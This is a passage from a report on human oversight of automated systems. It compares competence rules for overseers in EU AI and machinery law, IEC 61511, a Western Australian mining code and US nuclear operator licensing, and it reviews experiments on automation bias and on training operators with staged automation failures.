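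A manufacturer will therefore have to design AI machinery for human oversight, but the AI Act will not require the purchaser to choose a competent overseer. On a literal reading, even Article 4 no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, because the amended text lists the few articles that do, and Article 4 is not among them. General EU workplace law still requires employers to train workers who use equipment, and the Machinery Regulation lets countries set their own rules for protecting those workers.

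The Machinery Regulation is unusual in defining a supervisor, as "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery", such as a driverless loader in a quarry. The definition sets no qualification for the role. Most of the regulation applies only from 20 January 2027, and it does not cover seagoing ships or the machinery on board.

The European Union puts the detailed duties on the manufacturer. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation requires intervention. The supervisor may control the machine remotely only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not be able to run without this supervisory function, and its control system must ensure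 safety by itself even when a supervisor gives an order.

This arrangement fits Bainbridge's account of human attention. The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", and manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A supervisor who can only stop the loader also needs little of the manual skill that fades without use. But the arrangement relies on the alert, which a designer can hardly guarantee for a situation nobody foresaw. A supervisor who looks up only when the alert sounds will make an omission error whenever the alert fails.

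Under the EU's machinery regulation, manufacturers must first remove hazards or minimise the risks, then add protection, and finally inform users of the remaining risks and indicate whether they need particular training. If a category of machinery is seriously dangerous and similar grave accidents keep happening, the European Commission can add it to the list for the strictest assessment procedures, even if the manufacturer says that training could reduce the risk. Machine-learning components that ensure safety functions are already on that list and must pass an assessment. The regulation provides no comparable assessment for the people who supervise them.

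### Operators of process plants

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Such a system is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings a process to a safe state when the process becomes dangerous. At a reactor, it might cut the feed once the temperature passes a limit, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Safety regulators in several countries treat the standard as good practice, though it is not a law.

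Under the 2016 edition, everyone involved in the life of the safety system, from design to operation and maintenance, must be competent for the work they are accountable for. The company must have a procedure for managing competence, and must assess people periodically and whenever someone new takes over a role. It should consider factors such as knowledge of the process, the possible consequences of an accident, and how new and complex the technology is. That last factor would be a reason to demand more of staff when a plant introduces AI.

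The training requirements for operators are more specific. Operators must learn:

- at what point the system acts and what it then does;
- which hazard it guards against;
- when they may bypass it, and what follows if they do;
- when and how to use the manual shutdown;
- what to do when an alarm reports a fault in the safety system itself.

The last item concerns a failure of automation that has already set off an alarm, but the fouled cooling pipes would not set one off. A plant could train every operator thoroughly on the shutdown system without anyone practising how to find a fault like this. The standard also lets the company choose the form of assessment, which could be a simulator test, an interview or a manager's signature on a checklist.

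### Driverless trucks in Western Australia

Western Australia's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, developed *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) with mine operators and equipment makers. It is a code for driverless trucks, loaders, drills and bulldozers. Under the code, the company running the system should train its personnel to operate the equipment and to follow procedures in areas where autonomous machines work. It should also give everyone on site general awareness training about the hazards. The code's recommended controls include "competency-based training and assessment of workers".

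In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A court may still use the recommendations to decide what precautions were reasonably practicable. A mine may use a different method from the one recommended if it is at least as safe. After an accident, a company that had never assessed its staff would have to explain what it did instead.

An awareness course for the whole site mainly protects people who might walk or drive into a truck's path. Watching the trucks' automation for faults is a separate skill. A mine could follow the advice on competency-based assessment by testing that skill with a deliberately introduced fault, such as a false truck position. It could also follow the advice by checking instead that workers know how to enter an autonomous area safely, which is also a competence and much easier to assess.

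The Department of Mines and Petroleum excluded remote operations centres from the code, though they are among the places where people are most likely to supervise machines from a screen. The code also refers to mining safety laws from 1994 and 1995, which the state replaced with new work safety legislation in 2022. WorkSafe Western Australia, the current regulator, still describes the code in terms of the old laws on its page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*.

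### Licensed operators at US nuclear plants

Nuclear operators in the United States work under much stricter rules, although the automation they watch is mostly conventional. Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 55) requires anyone who handles a reactor's controls, except trainees under supervision, to hold an operator's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Anyone who directs licensed operators needs a senior operator's licence. Under the long-standing text, applicants must pass a written examination and an operating test, which for power reactors includes a walk through the plant and a session on a simulator.

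The regulation lists 13 kinds of knowledge and ability, from which examiners draw a representative sample for the operating test. Candidates may have to identify alarms and other signals and take the right action, explain what instrument readings mean, and control the plant in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. They may also have to show that they can work as part of the control-room team. Candidates demonstrate these abilities to an examiner, so a certificate of attendance cannot replace the test.

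An operator's licence lasts six years. During that time, operators follow a continuing requalification programme in cycles of no more than two years, with a comprehensive written examination and an operating test every year. The law requires the programme to include practice with specified events, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction and the failure of nuclear instruments. Operators must practise both on a two-year cycle and may do so on a simulator.

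To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Someone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to licensed duty. Like the sea-time rules for ships' officers, this rule measures hours worked, not faults caught, but here the hours are required in addition to the annual test.

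Part 55 does not explicitly require an operator to find a fault that has set off no alarm. An operator who identifies an alarm, or explains an instrument reading that the examiner has pointed out, is responding to a prompt. The regulation lets whoever designs the simulator test decide whether to include such faults.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must be competent | In what | Shown how | Renewed |
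|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate or use AI | AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | Measures taken by the employer | No interval set |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People assigned to oversee high-risk AI | Monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping it | Left to the deployer | No interval set |
| Machinery Regulation | No qualification in the definition of supervisor | Any particular training the manufacturer indicates | Left to employers and national law | Left to employers and national law |
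| IEC 61511 | Everyone involved with the safety system, including operators | Their own tasks; for operators, how the system works and when to bypass it or shut down | Assessment in a form the company chooses | Periodically |
| Western Australian mining code | Mine workers, outside remote operations centres | Operating equipment and working in autonomous areas | Competency-based assessment (recommended) | Through the mine's regular reviews of its controls |
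| 10 CFR Part 55 | Licensed reactor operators and senior operators | Running the plant in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | Written examination and operating test | Operating test yearly; programme every two years at most; licence every six years |

Only the nuclear rules require people to show an examiner that they can recognise trouble and respond to it. IEC 61511 requires an assessment and the mining code recommends one, but a company could satisfy either without testing whether anybody notices a fault. Article 26 requires competence but not proof of it. Under Article 4, evidence of training will normally be enough. The Machinery Regulation requires even less, since a manufacturer only has to indicate whether training is needed.

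### Flexible wording and the problem of checking it

The argument for wording Article 4 loosely is that it covers very different employers, such as a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers and a company that runs a gas network. In the Omnibus, the European Union argues that strict literacy obligations do not suit all of them and burden smaller firms in particular. AI Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026), but it provides AI courses and so has an interest in the duty surviving in some form.

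Detailed rules also go out of date, and training on a fixed list of faults can leave people with the brittle skills that Landman described. Accident risk differs between workplaces, so it would make little sense to put the controller of three quarry loaders through the same programme as a reactor operator. Few companies could afford a replica simulator for every control room.

Critics say that nobody can check compliance with a duty to have "necessary" competence. An inspector in a control room can count certificates, but has no agreed level of performance to compare the operators with. After an accident, the employer can say that the overseer was competent and made one mistake, which is hard to disprove from a single missed fault. Even an honest employer can't know in advance whether its training will satisfy the authority that may fine it.

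The argument from variety is convincing for Article 4 but much weaker for Article 26, which covers only high-risk systems. Employers using those systems already deal with equipment that can hurt people, and the law could require them to test overseers without dictating what the test contains. US nuclear law partly works this way. Each plant develops its own requalification programme, the NRC approves it, and the regulation sets which kinds of ability the test must sample and how often. Commission guidelines on Article 26 could similarly let a deployer choose test faults that suit its own system, provided it records how many of them its overseers catch and how often they intervene when nothing is wrong.

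Without such tests, inspectors will have to look for evidence in ordinary operation. The European Commission text requires deployers of a high-risk system to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. These logs may show when an overseer overrode the system, and sometimes what the system was doing when nobody intervened. But if the cooling fails once in five years, six months of logs will usually contain no fault for an overseer to catch.

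## Practice with automation that fails

Real faults can be years apart, so an employer can stage one in a simulator. Trainees then see the automation fail instead of only being told in a lecture that it can. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on whether this exposure makes people check the automation more and catch more of its failures. They used a small simulated plant that recorded almost everything the operator looked at.

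### How AutoCAMS works

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems control oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in the cabin, and each normally keeps its own value within a target range. Now and then a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor breaks. An automated aid detects such faults, names the cause and proposes what to do. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had their participants work through these steps:

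1. While the plant runs normally, the operator can inspect tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds.
2. When the aid detects a fault, it turns on a master alarm. The operator clicks on an icon to confirm having noticed.
3. The aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve, and a list of actions.
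4. The operator can open the relevant readings to see whether they fit the diagnosis.
5. The operator controls the faulty subsystem by hand and sends a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.
6. The operator checks that all values are back in range and switches the alarm off.

The aid can miss a fault and raise no alarm, or it can raise the alarm but name the wrong cause. In both cases, the operator has access to the readings needed to find the fault. The operator also has two side tasks that compete with monitoring, which are to write down one reading every minute and to click on a symbol that appears at random.

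The hidden readings let researchers use the log of mouse clicks to measure how much participants check the aid. For the alarm function, they count clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid is silent. For the diagnoses, they work out which readings a careful operator would need and calculate the share that the participant opened before ordering the repair. Someone who opens three of four such readings scores 0.75, and someone who accepts the diagnosis without opening any scores 0.

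This score measures checking against a standard, but the click count does not, so the count can show whether one group checks more often than another but not whether either checks often enough. Opening a reading here also takes more effort than glancing at a control-room screen. Real operators may therefore check more or less than these participants, and the differences between groups are more informative than the absolute levels.

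### Missed faults in training

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS, and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and handle faults manually. On the second day, they learned to use the aid in three 20-minute units with ten faults in all. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

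The aid then handled all ten faults correctly for about half of the students, the warned group, and missed two of the ten for the rest, the exposed group. To make sure the exposed students noticed both misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each unit. Exposure here therefore means a failure followed by feedback. Without feedback, a trainee who overlooks a seeded fault might conclude that everything had gone well.

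The test took place the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, diagnosed the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if a participant did not respond to a fault the aid had missed before a value went beyond the outer limits of its range.

| Measure | Warned group | Exposed group |
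|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last two rows give averages for all participants, because the groups hardly differed.

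At the first missed fault, the percentages correspond to 8 of 10 warned students and 2 of 11 exposed ones. The warned group should have had 12 members, so two seem to be missing from this comparison and three from the next. Bahner and colleagues do not explain why. If exposure made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would arise in fewer than one in a hundred experiments of this size.

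By the second missed fault, the warned group had almost caught up. The second fault was probably not much easier to spot, since the exposed group did equally well on both. Bahner and colleagues attribute the improvement to the warned students having now experienced a failure themselves. These students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the exposed group had learned from two in training. But in a real plant, the first missed alarm may be the one that causes an accident, so it matters a lot whether people learn this beforehand.

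The exposed students became more careful only about the function that had failed. They looked at the plant about a third more often while the aid was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the warned students did. Nearly three-quarters of all participants then ordered the wrong repair at the fourteenth fault, even though both groups had been through two missed alarms in the previous hour or so.

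Because of those shared failures, the fourteenth fault is a poor test of the difference between the groups. The first nine faults are a better test, because the warned students had not yet seen the aid fail. During those faults, the exposed students checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the warned students did. People who made one kind of error were also no more likely to make the other.

Checking the diagnoses would have helped. Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. Practice with missed alarms did not increase this kind of checking.

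The students reasonably distrusted only the alarms, because in their experience the alarm function had failed twice and the diagnoses had always been right. Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to judge each function by its own reliability. But ten faults are far too few to establish that a diagnostic function can be trusted, and the training gave these students no reason to doubt the diagnoses.

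The experiment also does not show whether the extra checking had drawbacks. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often participants raised an alarm when nothing was wrong, or whether the exposed group did worse on the side tasks. The exposed students may have become better at telling faults from normal operation, or just more suspicious in general.

### Wrong diagnoses in training

A companion experiment with 24 participants tested the reverse failure, in which the aid raised its alarms correctly during training but gave some false diagnoses. A control group again received only a warning. Bahner and colleagues report that the group exposed to the false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did, but did not look at the plant more often while the aid was silent.

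Across the two experiments, missed alarms taught people to keep watch when the aid raised no alarm, and wrong diagnoses taught them to check the diagnoses it gave. The second half of the companion result came from an exploratory analysis, which is weak evidence on its own because a long enough search through data will turn up some pattern. But Bahner and colleagues then predicted the corresponding pattern for missed alarms before testing it, and the prediction held.

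Far fewer people, 21 per cent, followed a wrong diagnosis in the companion experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). That figure covers both the warned and the exposed participants, so the lower rate cannot simply be credited to the training. About five people in all made the error, which is too few to say much about the difference between the groups. The experiment therefore shows that exposure increased checking, but only suggests that it reduced errors.

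The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote that review and also worked on these experiments, whose results seem to conflict with it. They are consistent if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some of the exposed students still overlooked each fault the automation missed. For an employer, a reduction from 80 to 18 per cent would be well worthwhile.

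### One failure followed by two hours of good advice

A trainee who returns to work will normally see the automation perform well for a long time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether later good experience weakens the effect of a bad one. They used a newer version of AutoCAMS, in which the aid carries out the whole repair as soon as the operator confirms its diagnosis.

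Eighty-eight engineering students first learned to diagnose seven faults by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and to always cross-check it. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours before another wrong one. All the students expected a session of five half-hour blocks, so they could not guess when the end was near.

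| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure was thus associated with a large drop in commission errors. Reichenbach and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

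Nearly all of the difference comes from the students who worked for half an hour. After two hours, the difference is one student. The benefit may have faded, or two or three students may have fallen in one cell rather than another by chance. Eleven errors in total are too few to tell which.

The early failure seems to have had a lasting effect on checking. In the two-hour groups, students who had experienced it opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and this gap did not shrink significantly from block to block. The students' stated trust fell sharply after the failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. An employer who relied on a trust questionnaire would therefore have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, even though the logs showed students checking as carefully as before.

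Reichenbach and colleagues expected a long run of correct advice to make people more careless, but they found no measurable effect of this kind. Among the students with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen 5. But two hours is a short time for a habit to form, and a supervisor may see a system work properly for several years.

The early failure also took place in the same session as the test, so it resembles a failure on someone's first morning with a new system more than training completed months earlier. Manzey and colleagues published the experiment again in their 2012 article, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

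### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Opening the right readings was not always enough. In another experiment in the 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups. One group diagnosed all faults by hand, and the other three had aids that took over different amounts of the work. These students had also heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it.

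The aids were very useful when they were right. In blocks with an aid, the students diagnosed close to 100 per cent of ordinary faults correctly, compared with 81 to 86 per cent when they worked by hand at the start. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

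Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had before, perhaps because something had made them stop and think. Those who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual pace.

Reichenbach and colleagues halted the simulation right after the final decision and asked participants what they had just seen. Eleven students had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall them, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall what they had checked.

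The numbers are small, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's remark that operators can write down readings without noticing them. An instructor who ticks a box whenever the trainee opens the right screen will therefore pass some people who aren't checking what it shows.

Students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the experiment with four groups, they completed 97.6 per cent of the steps needed to verify the simplest diagnoses, but 91.1 per cent for the most complex, which required them to operate part of the system and observe the effect. Students whose aid carried out the repairs left out more of these steps than the others did. Training with simple faults might therefore make a trainee's checking look better than it is.

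### Experiments with less favourable results

In a later experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process. Some had a fully reliable aid, some had one that gave wrong diagnoses, and some had one that missed faults. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test.

People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. The training had also produced different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

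In another experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with a system that worked either all the time or only half the time. They could choose between six levels of automation, and most chose one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them. In the test, the system was either fully reliable or right 60 per cent of the time. The training made little difference to performance or complacency. Participants became complacent when the test system was highly reliable and performed worse when it was less reliable.

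These results give reason to doubt that an afternoon of practice with planted faults will protect operators for years. But they differ from the Berlin experiments in several ways at once, so there are several possible explanations.

**The type of failure** accounts well for why people accepted wrong diagnoses after practice with missed faults. Bahner and colleagues found that practice with failures of one function gave no protection against failures of another, even on the day of training, so there was no protection to lose over a week's delay. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, also treat the two failures as different in kind, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice reflecting complacency.

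Practice with only one type of failure might even do harm. If an aid misses some faults but correctly diagnoses every fault it detects, a trainee may infer that its diagnoses can be trusted. In the 2008 experiment, however, exposed students were no more likely than warned students to accept the wrong diagnosis, so this harm is unproven.

The Berlin students saw an aid miss two faults in ten, or give one wrong diagnosis and then work well, so they could learn that a mostly reliable aid sometimes fails. People who train with a system that is wrong half the time learn that it is a bad system. When they later work with one that never fails, they may reasonably decide that someone has repaired it. This would explain why the 40-person experiment found so little, but none of these experiments varied only the failure rate in training.

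The number of failures in the test may explain the difference in results. Bahner's warned group caught up after one missed fault. With a system that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, everyone has that experience within minutes, so average performance over two and a half hours could hide a large advantage at the first failure. This would not explain the results for participants whose test system was fully reliable, because they never met a failure and could differ only in how much they checked.

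The Berlin experiments tested people within hours of practice, and only the 45-person experiment had a delay as long as a week. Differences in trust disappeared in that experiment, but Reichenbach's students also regained their trust within two hours and still kept checking. None of the experiments gave two groups the same practice and tested one immediately and the other later. Employers need that comparison because their refresher courses are months or years apart.

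This evidence best supports the type of failure as the explanation, because it accounts for results from separate experiments, including one in which the delay was too short to matter. The failure rate and the number of failures in the test could plausibly explain the weak effects in the 40-person experiment. The delay may matter as much as any of these, but the experiments cannot show how much.

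### Applying the results to professionals and AI

Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students resemble the people who operate such systems, and their participants were well trained for the task. But they acknowledge that effects which normally develop over months and years had to develop in a few hours.

Professional operators could benefit more than students, because they know their process better and may need only a small reminder to check the right reading. But they could also benefit less, since two planted faults may have little effect on someone who has seen the same system work for ten years. In Landman's experiment, unpredictable practice helped airline pilots with new failures, which gives some reason for optimism. However, those failures were in the aircraft, and the pilots did not have to judge advice from an automated aid.

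Recent evidence also suggests that people over-rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort resembles what Manzey and colleagues found with complicated checks. According to the same report, early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, which is a reason to arrange failures at the start. However, labelling data is very different from running a plant, and the experiment did not test whether practice with failures helps.

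AI may make it harder to decide which failures to practise. The AutoCAMS aid has an alarm function and a diagnostic function that can fail separately. A modern AI aid may produce the alarm, the diagnosis and the recommendation from one model. Its weaknesses may depend on conditions. For example, a camera system on an unmanned ship may recognise other vessels well in daylight but poorly when the sun is low over the water.

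A remote operator who has practised with a frozen picture might learn to check for frozen pictures but still trust the system in glare. The AutoCAMS experiments don't show whether people learn this narrowly, because they compared failures in different functions, not under different conditions. Until someone tests this, trainers would be wise to vary both the function that fails and the conditions. They would also have to revise the practice faults when a new version of the model or a drift in its accuracy changes where it goes wrong.

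### A training programme based on these results

Bahner and colleagues advise that training should include every automated function and the ways in which it can fail. For the reactor with the fouled cooling pipes, a set of seeded faults could look like this:

| Function | Seeded fault | What the trainee has to do without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The cooling valve creeps open and no alarm sounds | Notice the valve position and report it |
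| Diagnosis | The aid blames a faulty valve reading, although the pipes have fouled | Compare the diagnosis with other readings and reject it |
| Recommendation | The aid advises a faster feed when there is hardly any cooling left | Work out the remaining cooling and refuse |
| Automatic action | The system reports that it has cut the feed, but the feed continues | Check the flow and cut it by hand |

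The experiments covered only the first two kinds of failure. The others follow from the advice to include every function, so a company that used them in practice sessions would be applying a principle that researchers have tested in only a small share of the cases it covers.

Trainees need to be able to diagnose the process by hand before they face the first seeded fault. All the Berlin students had several hours of such practice, so the results do not show that exposure helps people who wouldn't know which reading to open. Trainees also need separate practice in manual control. In the experiment with four groups, students whose aid carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen within its range by hand, while students who still did this work themselves improved.

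The faults should then come without notice, mixed into a larger number of cases where the automation is right. Training worked with missed alarms in two of ten cases, and seems to have worked with one early wrong diagnosis when the automation gave advice, but no experiment has established an ideal rate. Some of the diagnoses should also take a lot of work to check, because people tend to skip those checks. A plain warning beforehand is easy to give, but in the 2008 experiment 8 of 10 people who received one were still unprepared for the first missed fault.

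After each exercise, the instructor should tell trainees which faults they missed. The instructor could also stop the simulation occasionally, just after a decision, and ask trainees what the readings were and whether those readings agreed with the automation. Reichenbach and colleagues used this method to investigate errors and did not test it as a way of teaching, but it would at least identify trainees who open every screen without taking in the information.

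The final assessment should take place on a later day and score each function separately, because a trainee who handles missed alarms well may still overlook wrong diagnoses. It should also include cases where the automation's advice is correct, to show which trainees reject it needlessly. The first unannounced failure of each function should count most, because trainees learn from it and their later results partly reflect that learning.

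## Warnings and awareness courses

Telling people that the automation can fail takes a few minutes, whereas practice with staged failures requires a simulator, an instructor and several hours. Awareness courses teach supervisors about a system's limits or about human error, but do not give them practice in catching faults. An employer could use such a course to meet the EU's softened duty on AI literacy.

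The content is usually about the system, human bias or responsibility. For the reactor with the fouled cooling pipes, an instructor could explain:

- **Limits of the system:** the alarm responds only to temperature.
- **Human bias:** people tend to accept an automated aid's advice and to overlook problems that it does not announce.
- **Responsibility:** the operator answers for the reactor, whatever the aid recommends.

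The AutoCAMS experiments measured what practice adds to a warning. They can't show how much a warning achieves by itself, because everyone in them had been told that the aid could make mistakes. Still, most students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid missed, so a group without a warning could hardly have done much worse.

### Telling people that the aid can fail

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at each landmark on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced most events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

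The aid missed 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong directions for 6 others. Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students remembered the warning. On average, they thought that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They therefore made their errors while underrating the aid, whereas a course on a system's limits is meant to correct people who overrate it. Relying on the aid also helped most of the time, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

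Longer training might achieve more than a warning. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation in a simulated flight task, plus 10 minutes of manual practice. The automation's reliability was low, moderate or high. The researchers then counted the malfunctions participants detected and the false alarms they raised.

In their summary, Singh and colleagues report that constant high reliability increased complacency, and they mention no benefit from the extra half hour. They would probably have mentioned a clear benefit, but the omission is weaker evidence than a reported null result. The study also did not test instruction alone, because the training involved the automation itself. For people with a highly reliable system, another half hour may have been just more time in which it worked well.

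### Teaching people about automation bias

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether it helps to teach people about the errors themselves. The 144 students did a shorter version of the same task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. All heard that the aid was imperfect, then received one of three instructions.

| Instruction | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
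| You must check every direction against them | 3.31 |
| You must check every direction, and these are the errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

A spoken explanation reduced the share of wrong directions that students followed from 64 to 43 per cent, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for so little teaching. This qualifies the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions cannot prevent automation bias, although the explanation did not eliminate the bias.

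Nothing else that Skitka tried made a measurable difference. The students overlooked an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid missed, and none of the instructions changed this significantly. Half of them saw the word "Verify" next to every direction, but this had no effect on either kind of error. Having a second person help watch the screen had no effect either. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) is the journal version of the experiment, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

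It is less certain that explaining bias worked better than a plain order to check. Skitka reports that difference as significant too, but a simple comparison based on the published averages and standard deviations, with 32 individuals or pairs per instruction, gives a p-value of about 0.14. Comparing the bias explanation with the mildest instruction gives about 0.004, which is much stronger evidence of a difference. Some or all of the benefit may therefore have come from the order to check, which the students with the bias explanation also received.

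Skitka also does not report whether these students rejected more of the correct directions. They took the test straight after the instruction and only had to glance at another part of the screen to check a direction. At a plant, an operator might have to make the same check weeks after the course, and it might involve opening several displays and doing a calculation.

When the aid gives a wrong direction, a supervisor who remembers the lesson can check it as it appears. When the aid misses an event, there is no message to check, so the supervisor has to keep looking at the gauges without being prompted. If the result carries over to the reactor, a lesson on bias might help an operator question the advice to feed it faster, but would not help the operator notice the valve creeping open.

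This does not explain why the "Verify" label failed, since it appeared at the right moment. Students may have learned to ignore it because it appeared with every direction, right or wrong.

### Reminders of responsibility

In the first experiment, Skitka analysed answers from 39 students who had the aid. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors. This feeling had a correlation of 0.44 with missing events and 0.66 with following wrong directions. This suggests that reminding people they remain responsible could help, but two experiments that tried to make people feel responsible had disappointing results.

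The study closest to a plant control room is *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, 2014). Participants learned to run a simulated process, with instructions about engagement and accountability meant to make some more attentive than others. An aid helped them diagnose and manage several routine faults. The aid then failed just as another fault occurred, and a second failure followed shortly afterwards.

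Participants diagnosed and managed the fault significantly worse at the first failure, and Clegg and colleagues found comparatively few differences between the more and less attentive groups. An instruction to stay attentive should help most at the first failure. It may have done little because people also need to know how to diagnose a fault without the aid.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights that allowed for both omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often.

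That finding is easy to overstate. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case a lecture on accountability would not make a careless pilot more careful. Mosier and colleagues also found the pattern only after their planned comparison had failed. Relying on such reminders also carries a practical risk, because an employer that has told its operators they are responsible can more easily blame them after an accident, even if the reminder never helped anyone catch a fault.

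### Limits or responsibility in driver training

Research on car drivers is more favourable to teaching responsibility. Driver-assistance systems can steer and keep a distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system cannot handle a situation. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared two remote courses, one on the situations in which the system might not work and the other focused on the driver's responsibility.

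The courses led to no difference in what people knew about the system or how far they intended to rely on it. Both lowered trust in situations that the system might not handle, but people who had learned about its limits also tended to be biased against the system as a whole. Interviews in DeGuzman's doctoral thesis (2023) suggest that this kind of course may put off drivers who have never used such a system. At a plant where operators cannot choose whether to use the automation, the same attitude might lead them to override it needlessly.

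DeGuzman then compared the courses in a driving simulator and added a group with no training, which the Skitka and AutoCAMS studies had lacked. All three groups drove with a monitor that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road. The course on the driver's responsibility improved how drivers relied on the automation, but the course on the automation's limits did not. The journal article on the experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports further benefits in events the training had covered.

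The result may be because drivers find it hard to remember a list of limits. A driver who has learned that the system may fail at roadworks must recall this when approaching them, whereas "keep watching the road" applies all the time. The list also goes out of date when the software changes.

It is harder to say why teaching responsibility worked for drivers but achieved so little with pilots and process operators. Drivers may not know that they are supposed to keep watching, while a professional pilot already knows who is responsible for the aircraft. A driver's responsibility also consists of one simple action, whereas a control-room operator who resolves to be responsible still has to decide which of several hundred readings to look at. A remote operator who is new to the job and unsure who is in charge of the ship may be more like the driver.

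The driving results concern reliance, and better reliance does not guarantee that people catch more failures. The results therefore justify telling new supervisors exactly what to watch and when to take over, but they give much weaker support to general appeals to responsibility.

### Confidence when overseeing an AI agent

People who feel sure they have checked an AI system's work may still have missed its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people oversee an AI agent that wrote short computer programs. The study measured confidence and fault detection in the same people, but it did not test any training or involve industrial plants.

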